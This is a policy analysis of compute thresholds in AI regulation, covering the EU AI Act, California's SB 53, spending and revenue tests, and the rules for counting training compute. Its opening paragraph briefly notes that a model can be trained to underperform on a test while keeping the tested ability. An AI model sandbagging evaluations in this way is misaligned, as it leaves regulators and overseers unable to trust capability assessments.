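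Outsiders can also check compute, because the cloud company that rents out the chips knows how much a customer has used and can confirm the amount without seeing the model's design or training data. Checking a model's abilities is much more intrusive, because the inspector needs access to the model and often has to rerun the tests. Compute is harder to manipulate too. Using less of it generally means a weaker model, whereas a developer can train a model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability being tested.

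A compute threshold mostly covers rich developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the computing for a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and for one of 10^26 about $70 million. The threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups, but also some developers with more dangerous products. Specialised biology tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A company that adapts someone else's model usually adds only about 1% to the original compute, although such later changes can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler would leave these later stages out of the count and lower the threshold to allow for them, perhaps by a factor of ten, but whether to count them is disputed.

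They also want compute to play a limited role. They argue that rules on copyright, privacy and discrimination in hiring, along with ordinary liability for harm, should apply whatever a model's size.

### Hooker's objection and the falling cost of ability

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, makes the main case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She questions whether a model's risk changes at any particular amount of compute, and argues that the relationship between the two is highly uncertain and changing fast, so thresholds in their present form will probably fail to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which are a first filter and can be crude if closer examination follows. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken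 gradually.

The pace of that weakening matters a great deal. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability after m months is

C(m) = C(0) × 2^(−m/9).

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. If the compute needed to reach a given capability has kept halving every nine months, it fell about tenfold in the 30 months to December 2026 (2^(30/9) ≈ 10). A model that would have needed 10^25 FLOP when the Act passed would now need about 10^24, so the EU threshold would no longer cover it.

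Similarly, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, revealed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the company's largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure and Anthropic's can both be true if they concern different models.

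When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a threshold there was meant to catch the models that came after the best ones of the day. By late 2026, some much better models had been trained with less compute than that. This strongly supports Hooker's view that the relationship between compute and capability shifts, but it doesn't show that compute is useless as a measure. The largest models may still be the most capable, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably still cover most of the leading models.

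Developers have also changed where they use their compute. Through the early 2020s, most gains came from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), that period suited regulators because progress required scarce chips and energy, which governments could track. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between compute and performance, also gave a rough forecast of the next model's abilities. Rules based on the scale of pretraining weaken as other ways of improving a model become more important.

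A lawmaker could try to account for better algorithms by setting the threshold in effective compute, which is the compute a model would have needed to perform as well without those algorithms. If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and methods four times as efficient as the reference methods, its effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. An efficient developer could then no longer stay under the threshold by using better algorithms. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now, because researchers have no agreed performance test to base it on, nobody can measure it before training, and publishing it could expose a developer's methods.

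Another candidate is pretraining loss, the error in a model's predictions after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and pause at each one until they understand their models better. Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems, so a developer could make a model far more capable without changing its loss. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

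### Do compute thresholds protect small developers?

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked on AI safety at OpenAI, disagreed over whether compute thresholds help small companies. Achiam criticized standards based on compute, while Shavit defended them as a way to protect small developers.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* had already made a fuller case for compute thresholds in 2024, after California's governor questioned whether compute was the right basis for regulation. It argues that if a law instead regulated models according to how dangerous they are, somebody would have to test every new model to find out. Large companies can pay for thousands of such tests, but many start-ups can't. Under a compute threshold, a start-up whose models fall below it doesn't have to prove that they are safe. The article also rejects spending and user numbers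 as substitutes, because they track a model's performance less closely than compute does, and the number of users is known only after release.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, had argued the opposite in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He points out that start-ups, academics and Chinese companies facing American export controls have the strongest reasons to learn to train with less compute, and that they publish many of their methods. Once a threshold exists, large companies also have a reason to use less compute. If he is right, a compute threshold protects small developers partly because it underestimates what their models can do.

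The protection also weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. A run of 10^25 FLOP that cost $7 million in mid-2024 would therefore cost about $3 million at the end of 2026, which a start-up can pay out of a single funding round. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Sacks warned in November 2026 that a threshold at that level would impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. He has an interest as an investor in start-ups, but these figures support his warning.

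Shavit's defence therefore works for a threshold that somebody keeps raising. Each increase exempts companies whose models, thanks to better algorithms, may be more capable than the best models were when the threshold took effect. Heim and Koessler call this a dilemma, because better algorithms are a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise it.

Whether a threshold should rise with the leading models depends on whether the danger comes from what a model can do or from how far ahead it is of other models. If a leading model finds flaws in common software and engineers repair them, a slightly weaker model that arrives a year later finds much less to exploit, and lawmakers can safely raise the threshold. Instructions for making a pathogen may be just as dangerous whether they come from the best model in the world or the fiftieth best. A threshold that rises with the leading models would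 then exempt models that still pose this risk.

### Money spent on training

A spending threshold seems easier to understand, since legislators and voters know what $100 million is and almost nobody has a sense of how much 10^26 operations is. It also exempts small developers by design. But a model's cost is its compute multiplied by a price that differs between companies and changes over time.

Suppose two developers each train a model with 10^26 FLOP on rented chips that cost $1.80 an hour and can each perform 10^15 operations a second. One runs its chips at 70% of their peak speed and pays about $71 million. The other manages only 40% and pays $125 million. A spending threshold of $100 million would cover the second developer but not the first, although their models may be identical. A company that designs its own chips can also stay under the threshold more easily because it doesn't pay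 a supplier's margin. The same is true of a laboratory whose government provides its computers.

Falling chip prices move a spending threshold in the opposite direction from a compute threshold. The table starts from Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure and assumes prices keep falling at the rate they cite.

| Years after mid-2024 | Cost of a 10^26 FLOP run | Compute that $70 million buys |
|---|---|---|
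| 0 | $70 million | 1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2.1 | $35 million | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 4.2 | $18 million | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 6.3 | $9 million | 8 × 10^26 FLOP |

Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers developers with smaller and smaller budgets, while a fixed spending threshold exempts larger and larger models. Better algorithms further increase the capability that developers can reach without crossing a spending threshold. If algorithms kept improving at the nine-month rate while compute kept getting cheaper, $70 million would buy almost 200 times as much effective compute after 4.2 years as it did at the start. A spending threshold spares small firms but is a poor safeguard against danger, because it exempts any model trained for less than the set amount, however capable.

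Lawmakers can remove the advantage of cheap hardware by pricing every training run at the market rate for rented chips. A spending threshold then becomes a compute threshold that rises automatically as chips get cheaper. Some legislators may want that, but they should choose it knowingly, because "$100 million" sounds like a fixed limit.

### Regulating the firm

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Such laws would apply to companies above a certain size, usually measured by revenue or by spending on research and development. The asset threshold for American banks already works this way, since it depends on the size of the bank and not on its individual loans.

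Measuring a company's spending or revenue has advantages over counting operations. Regulators don't have to decide whether an updated model is a new one, or which stages of training to include. Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning doesn't change a company's size. Some dangers also come from the company more than from any released model. For example, thieves may steal its methods, or its staff may rely on powerful systems that the public never sees.

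The choice of measure affects which developers a threshold covers. A revenue threshold covers companies that already sell a lot, including software companies that earn billions from modest models, and exempts those that have not started selling. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion within months without a product on the market. A well-funded newcomer could train a very capable model before it had any revenue. A state-backed laboratory might never have any, because the government funds it. Companies normally earn revenue from a model after they release it, so a revenue threshold is least likely to cover a new developer's first dangerous model.

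A threshold based on research and development spending is better at catching the newcomer, which has to pay for chips and staff before it has a model. It works less well for the state-backed laboratory, which may not publish its accounts or list its computers in them. It also misses the developer who matches the leaders on a small budget. The law would have to define what counts as research and development, too. A search company could count thousands of engineers as AI researchers or hardly any, and unless the law excludes safety research, testing its models more thoroughly moves a company closer to the threshold.

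A developer-based rule suits duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting its systems from theft. It is less suited to a duty to test a dangerous model, because a company's size is little help in identifying which of its models need testing and no help in identifying a small company's dangerous models.

### How exact the line has to be

Disagreement over what to measure matters less when the duties are light. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label requirement is process. They agree that compute and cost can be poor proxies. If the law could stop a developer from releasing a model, they would want a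 careful weighing of costs and benefits and criteria that regulators can change. If the law only requires developers to register, the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork, which they call a "practically negligible" harm.

In the first section's invented figures, moving from a high threshold to a low one covered four more dangerous models and 28 more harmless ones, which shows how much the duty matters.

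- If the duty is a registration form that costs $20,000 to prepare, the 28 harmless developers waste $560,000 between them, or $140,000 for each extra dangerous model.
- If the duty is a safety programme that costs $5 million, they waste $140 million, or $35 million for each extra dangerous model.

The low threshold is easy to choose in the first case and hard to choose in the second, which supports Heim and Koessler's principle that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. They also favor higher thresholds for stricter duties. They make an exception to the principle when a threshold is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies, which can bear the cost of a mistake.

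Critics worry that light duties will grow heavier. Once a law has defined a class of "frontier" developers, a later legislature can attach licences or bans to the definition without asking again whether the class was well drawn. Casper and colleagues answer that any such step would need its own decision, and that registrations would give legislators better information for making it. That is a fair reply about democratic choice, but the practical problem remains because legislators tend to reuse existing definitions. The list of 15 goals for regulators that Casper and colleagues propose also goes well beyond registration, to independent assessments of a developer's risks. These assessments are still process regulation, but they require more than filling in a form, so the argument that the cost is negligible doesn't apply to them. Legislators who start with registration should therefore set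 the threshold again whenever they add a serious duty.

### Combined tests

Lawmakers can combine measures of compute, spending and revenue. California already does this in part, by reserving its heavier duties for frontier developers with large revenues. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes combining all three. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

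Whom such a rule covers depends largely on whether it joins its conditions with "and" or "or". If a rule has two conditions, "and" means a developer must meet both to be covered, while "or" means meeting one is enough. The six developers below are invented.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | AI revenue | AI research spending | Compute above 10^25 | Anthropic's test | Any one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
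| Leading laboratory | 5 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $8 billion | covered | covered | covered |
| Well-funded newcomer | 2 × 10^26 | none | $1.5 billion | covered | covered | covered |
| State-backed laboratory | 1 × 10^26 | none | $300 million | covered | not covered | covered |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $50 million | $40 million | covered | not covered | covered |
| Software company | 3 × 10^24 | $2 billion | $600 million | not covered | not covered | covered |
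| Efficient laboratory | 8 × 10^24 | $30 million | $50 million | not covered | not covered | not covered |

Compute alone covers four of the six developers, and Anthropic's test covers two. Anthropic's test includes the newcomer only because research spending can count instead of revenue. The start-up and the state-backed laboratory gain most from combining compute with a financial test, because both become exempt. The laboratory's model used five times the start-up's compute, but its government supplies the chips, which keeps its own spending low. The broadest rule covers both, but it also covers the software company, whose models are small.

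The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported in June 2026 that the proposed test would capture only a small number of companies. Sacks, however, described a bill circulating in Congress as written by Anthropic and predicted that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in an October post carried in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If the bill keeps the financial conditions, a start-up that earns $50 million a year from AI and spends $40 million on AI research stays outside, even if its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. His prediction still has some basis, because 10^25 FLOP costs only about $3 million. Meeting the compute condition is becoming possible for any established software company, so the test is turning into a test of company size. Raising the compute threshold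 would make it exclude more companies again, but it would also exempt large companies that train good models with less compute.

Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with the number of users, to catch the most widely used models as well as the most capable. The EU AI Act lists the number of users among the criteria the Commission may weigh when it designates a model, and presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Counting users helps with harms that grow with use, such as a fault that affects millions of people at once, but the number is known only after release.

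An efficient laboratory would not meet any of the tests in the table. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, and that lawmakers may then want a threshold based on capabilities. Until then, it proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

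## Deciding what counts as training compute

The effect of a compute threshold depends as much on which operations count as training as on the number chosen. Two laws can both set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and cover different developers if one counts only pretraining, the first long stage of training, and the other counts all the compute a developer uses to improve the model.

There is no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier tests and later improvements. The preamble to the EU's AI Act is broader, covering the methods a developer uses to enhance a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*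 (2025) turn this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them and can revise them without amending the Act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has one sentence on the subject, which counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

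| Kind of compute | Commission's guidelines | SB 53 | Who gains if it is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | counted | counted | all large developers |
| Reinforcement learning | counted | counted | laboratories that improve small base models heavily |
| Generating synthetic data | counted unless the data is public | not mentioned | developers that already own a strong model |
| Failed runs and experiments | not counted | not mentioned | laboratories with large research programmes |
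| Fine-tuning someone else's model | makes the firm a provider only above a third of the original compute | counted, but unclear for outside firms | firms that build on open-weight models |
| Training the parent of a distilled model | not counted | not mentioned | developers that distil |
| Running the finished model | not counted | not mentioned | developers whose models work longer on each answer |

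### Reinforcement learning on a small base model

Pre-training used to make up so much of the total that the other items hardly mattered. Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Erben and colleagues estimate that later training on example answers added only about 1%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later used about 20% of R1's compute on the stages after pre-training.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, the developer scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six, but a developer may produce far more attempts than it learns from, so producing attempts can take more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. By Erben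 and colleagues' figures, it used about 540 times as much compute to choose a move as to learn from it.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a small base model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The model learns from only one in 21 of its attempts, so producing the attempts takes 7 × 10^24 of that 8 × 10^24 FLOP and learning takes 1 × 10^24.

| What the count includes | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
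|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 4 × 10^24 | no |
| Pre-training and learning from attempts | 5 × 10^24 | no |
| Pre-training, learning and producing attempts | 1.2 × 10^25 | yes |

The Commission's general rule gives the last total, so the developer would have to notify the Commission. SB 53 names reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether the compute used to produce the attempts counts. If every compute figure were ten times larger, California's coverage of the developer would depend on whether it does.

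Leaving out reinforcement learning would help laboratories that start from a base model trained with relatively little compute. How many it would help depends on reinforcement learning's share of total compute. If that share is s, the omission would move every model whose pre-training took between (1 − s) × 10^25 and 10^25 FLOP below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the range is 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. At two thirds, as in the example, it starts at 3.3 × 10^24.

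Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together account for less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. This would save paperwork, but a developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report as little as about 9.6 × 10^24. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material produced by a model. If the data is not public, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples the developer threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten and must count all 100. If the generating model is the same size as the new one, each token kept takes 26 operations per parameter, compared with six for a token written by a person. Generating ten tokens takes 20 of the 26, and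 training on one takes the other six.

The rule is hardest on developers that select their private data strictly. Public synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. This exemption helps developers that use data others have released.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the generation of any data that other models could reuse. Such data keeps its value whichever model trains on it, much like a collection of human writing, and they want the count to treat companies that make their own data the same as companies that buy it. A buyer may also be unable to find out how much compute was used to generate the data. UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, was made using 17 models, many from companies that had not disclosed their compute. These are good practical objections, but the AI Act's preamble names synthetic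 data generation, so the Commission could hardly have ignored it.

### Failed runs and safety tests

Developers train many experimental models before the final one. The European Commission doesn't count the compute used for these experiments if they improve the final model only through what people learn from them. SB 53 counts "the original training run" and later changes, so it seems to leave out experiments too.

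Suppose two laboratories each train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. One spent another 3 × 10^25 on experiments, while the other followed published methods. Neither crosses the European threshold. If experiments counted, only the first laboratory would be covered, although the two models may be equally capable. Excluding experiments therefore makes sense if the aim is to find dangerous models, even though this most benefits the laboratories with the largest research budgets. If the aim were to find the companies most likely to make the next advance, there would be good reason to count experiments.

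The Commission also excludes compute spent purely on evaluating a model or on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A spending threshold can discourage such testing, and the exclusion avoids this. Erben and colleagues advise against a similar exemption for safety training, because the same techniques often also make a model more capable.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

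A firm can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of data. The AI Act doesn't specify when this makes the firm the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. As a guide, the European Commission treats the firm as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

Suppose the original model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and another firm fine-tunes it with 10^24 more. The firm would become a provider if it used a third of the original compute, about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so it has no provider's duties. Yet the model it now offers took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in all, about twice the European threshold. If the original developer had done the same fine-tuning, the extra compute would have counted toward the developer's total.

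At about $3 million per 10^25 FLOP, the firm's fine-tuning costs about $300,000, and reaching the one-third threshold would cost about $2 million. A firm that spent that much would take on the duties for models with systemic risk, including notification, risk assessment and protection against theft.

The rule uses a fraction because larger models need more compute to train on the same amount of data. A fixed amount would cover a modest change to a large model but miss a thorough reworking of a small one. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed amount and would have treated a covered model as new once somebody had fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

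The one-third rule has an obvious weakness, because adapting a model can improve it a great deal but usually takes only about 1% of the compute used to train it. The Commission justifies the duties above one third partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is doubtful for a model that anyone can download. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

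The original developer's disclosures also affect firms that build on its model. If a firm doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a threshold in its place. The firm then becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or more than a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. For example, if a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the threshold for systemic risk, a firm that knows this figure can add up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP before it becomes a provider. A firm that can't estimate the figure can add only 3.3 × 10^22, about a ninetieth as much. Small firms therefore benefit when open-weight developers publish their compute.

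The rule changed during drafting in a way that favoured established developers. Under the April 2025 draft, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, a company that modified its own model using more than a third of the original compute had created a new model. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, shows that the final July version applies this test only to outside firms. A developer's own later training, however extensive, now counts as part of the same model, so the developer updates its existing documents instead of starting again.

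Foo (2025), in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, reported that the guidelines were meant to counter companies' criticism of the regulatory burden. A Commission spokesperson explained the one-third rule to the technology news site The Stack by pointing out that many businesses in the EU do not develop their own general-purpose models. The rule spares most of those businesses and leaves nobody clearly responsible for risks that their modifications add.

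SB 53 is less clear about outside firms. It counts the compute a developer uses to fine-tune "a preceding foundation model", without specifying whose model that may be. But it also defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so the more natural reading is that the law doesn't cover a firm that adds a little compute to someone else's frontier model. California requires a new report when a developer substantially changes its own frontier model, and large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial.

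### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model. The student can acquire much of the parent's ability with far less compute. Large companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and outsiders can distill another company's model by training on its answers, as US agencies accuse several Chinese firms of doing.

When a student model is distilled from a parent model's answers, the European Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent from the student's total. Suppose training the parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generating its answers took 10^24 and training the student on them took 3 × 10^24. If the answers are private, they count as synthetic data, so the student's total includes the compute used to generate them and comes to 4 × 10^24, below the European threshold. Including the parent's training would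 raise the total to 5.4 × 10^25. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation, and its wording gives little reason to add the parent's compute to a separate student model's total.

If a distilled model's training compute includes its parent's, the threshold covers every small model distilled from a large one, however limited it is, and outside developers would need a compute figure that only the parent's owner has. If the parent's compute is excluded, the threshold misses distilled models that are nearly as capable as a covered parent. Excluding it is more workable, but makes the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold more important.

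The exclusion may help outsiders more than the parent models' owners. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make the boundaries between models hard to draw. A company that distils its own covered model might therefore remain under the same duties, while an outsider that distils the same model starts a new compute count.

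### Compute spent when the model runs

A model also uses compute each time it answers a question. Developers can improve the answers by letting a model reason for longer or by having it make many attempts and pick the best. According to Erben and colleagues, a fairly small model might reach advanced capabilities this way. They would still leave this compute out of thresholds for developers, because the decision to use it comes after training and is often made by a customer. They would count the compute used for the same techniques during training.

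Neither law counts the compute that customers use. Counting it would make a model's total rise with its popularity, even if the model became no more capable. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If it writes a billion such answers a day, it uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP daily and reaches 10^25 after 50 days.

A limit on the compute used for a single answer would track a model's ability more closely. If the same model makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, the answer takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, a thousand times as much as before. But this amount depends on the user's budget, so nobody can know it before training. Leaving run-time compute out of the threshold favours developers whose models gain most from it, which is a reason for legally required tests to use a generous run-time budget.

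### Who can check the count

Regulators mostly have to rely on the developer's own figure. The European Commission asks developers to give the estimate to two significant figures and describe their method. Cloud companies' records give only an upper limit on training compute, because the chips may also have done other work. The legal figure also excludes compute used for experiments, tests and some synthetic data.

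Hardware records cannot show which technique each operation was used for. A calculation based on the model's design can separate the techniques, but it requires the size of the model and its dataset, which many developers keep secret. Excluding a technique from the count may therefore make the threshold fairer but the developer's figure harder to check. For this reason, Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques when regulators rely on hardware records.

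They would ask developers for both a hardware estimate and a design estimate. The two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across the 23 estimates they compared, and earlier research found differences of up to a factor of two. Regulators could therefore treat only a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong. A developer that falsified both figures consistently would pass. Cloud records are less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. About three quarters of data centres are also outside Europe.

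A regulator can also look for models that perform much better than their declared compute would suggest, though this check would flag honest laboratories with efficient methods along with dishonest ones. Employees may be the best source of information, since they know what a company actually ran, and both the EU and California protect those who report violations.

### How far to trust outside estimates

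Researchers also estimate training compute from public information. *Estimation*, the guide to the research group Epoch AI's widely used database of models, explains how the group's staff do this. They use the developer's figure if there is one. Otherwise they calculate compute from the model's design or hardware, or infer it from test scores. They label each record by how far the true value may lie from the estimate in either direction, with 90% confidence.

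| Label | Possible error | Range for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Estimate needed for the whole range to exceed 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 6.5 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

An estimate of twice the European threshold leaves open whether the model is above it, whatever confidence label Epoch AI gives the estimate. The labels can overstate the doubt about compute, because each one reflects the least certain of the figures for compute, model size and dataset size. But Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, since it rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. The best-known commercial models, which regulators most need to know about, can be among the hardest to estimate.

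The database doesn't follow the Commission's counting rules either. It records fine-tuning separately from the main total, so a heavily fine-tuned model could be over the legal threshold while its entry is below it. When The Stack reported on the guidelines, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, the threshold for a general-purpose model, and another 126 that might be above it. Kumar and Manning likewise warn that their forecast of the number of models does not translate directly into the number the AI Act will cover.

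A regulator can reasonably use outside estimates to decide which companies to question and to reject an implausible claim about a well-documented model far above the threshold. For a model near the threshold, the estimates are too rough, so the regulator needs the developer's records.

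## Setting and revising the number in the European Union

European lawmakers settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, and it has not changed since, although AI companies have trained dozens of models above it. The AI Act's drafters expected the number to change and gave the European Commission the task of updating it, so governments and companies that dislike the number have lobbied the Commission instead of trying to pass a new law.

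### Duties above 10^25 FLOP and how to contest them

Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Tests can also establish that a model has them.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models above the threshold must also test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and reduce any risks to the EU as a whole. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. A developer who releases a model under a free licence without charging for it can skip much of the documentation and need not appoint a representative in the EU, but these exemptions apply only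 below the threshold.

Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act, providers should know this before training ends. Erben and colleagues think a developer is normally sure of this one to three weeks before the main training run starts, so the deadline can fall before there is a model to examine.

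A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider. If it refuses, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that stops complying while it waits risks being in breach.

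As the threshold ages, providers can more easily argue that a model above it is not among the most capable. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was among the best in the world in 2023, but the developer of a model trained with that much compute in late 2026 could often show that it is well behind. If the threshold is outdated, rebuttals meant for exceptional cases become routine, and each one takes up the time of the provider's lawyers and the Commission's staff.

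Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it does not specify whether to raise or lower it. The article mentions better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it.

The Commission makes the change by delegated act, a legal instrument for adjusting details of a law without passing a new one. Parliament and the member states can object within three months, or six if they extend the period, but they can't amend the text. Changing the threshold this way is much easier than replacing GWP100, on which nearly every country has built its climate target. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, adds that a delegated act could also introduce further thresholds.

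### The bargain of 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. It sorted uses of AI by risk, so that a program for screening job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. The member states and Parliament added the chapter later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) attributes the change to the arrival of ChatGPT during the negotiations. It criticises the compute thresholds for breaking with a previously technology-neutral framework.

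In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules on the models themselves out of the AI Act. In a joint paper, they argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, and that developers of large models should follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, also wanted the law to concentrate on products. One of its advisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The company had an obvious interest in the outcome because it hoped to catch up with American rivals by building large models of its own.

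The three governments did not get what they wanted. The December agreement put binding duties on providers of all general-purpose models, and heavier ones on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It kept a code, but only as one way for a provider to show that it complies with the law.

Epoch AI's later estimates show how few models the threshold would have caught at the time.

| Model | Developer | Public by | Estimated training compute |
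|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

All three developers are American. Inflection AI reported a figure of exactly 10^25, and the Act applies only above that number, so even its model might not have been covered.

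Mistral's own models were then far below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that Mistral Large 2, released that July, took 2.1 × 10^25. The first estimate is based on the reported cost of training and a cloud company's prices, so the true figure could easily be on either side of the threshold. The second is also rough, but more clearly above it. The threshold affected only American companies when negotiators chose it, but within eight months it probably also covered France's leading AI developer.

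### The campaign to raise the threshold

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that by the summer of 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist well known for warning about the dangers of AI, also supported an update, together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted a firmer one.

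The Commission planned to brief the member states that September. It preferred to keep the threshold out of the Digital Omnibus, its package of reforms to simplify EU digital law. Governments and members of Parliament have more influence over an omnibus, where they can trade the threshold against other items, than over a delegated act, which they can only let through or block.

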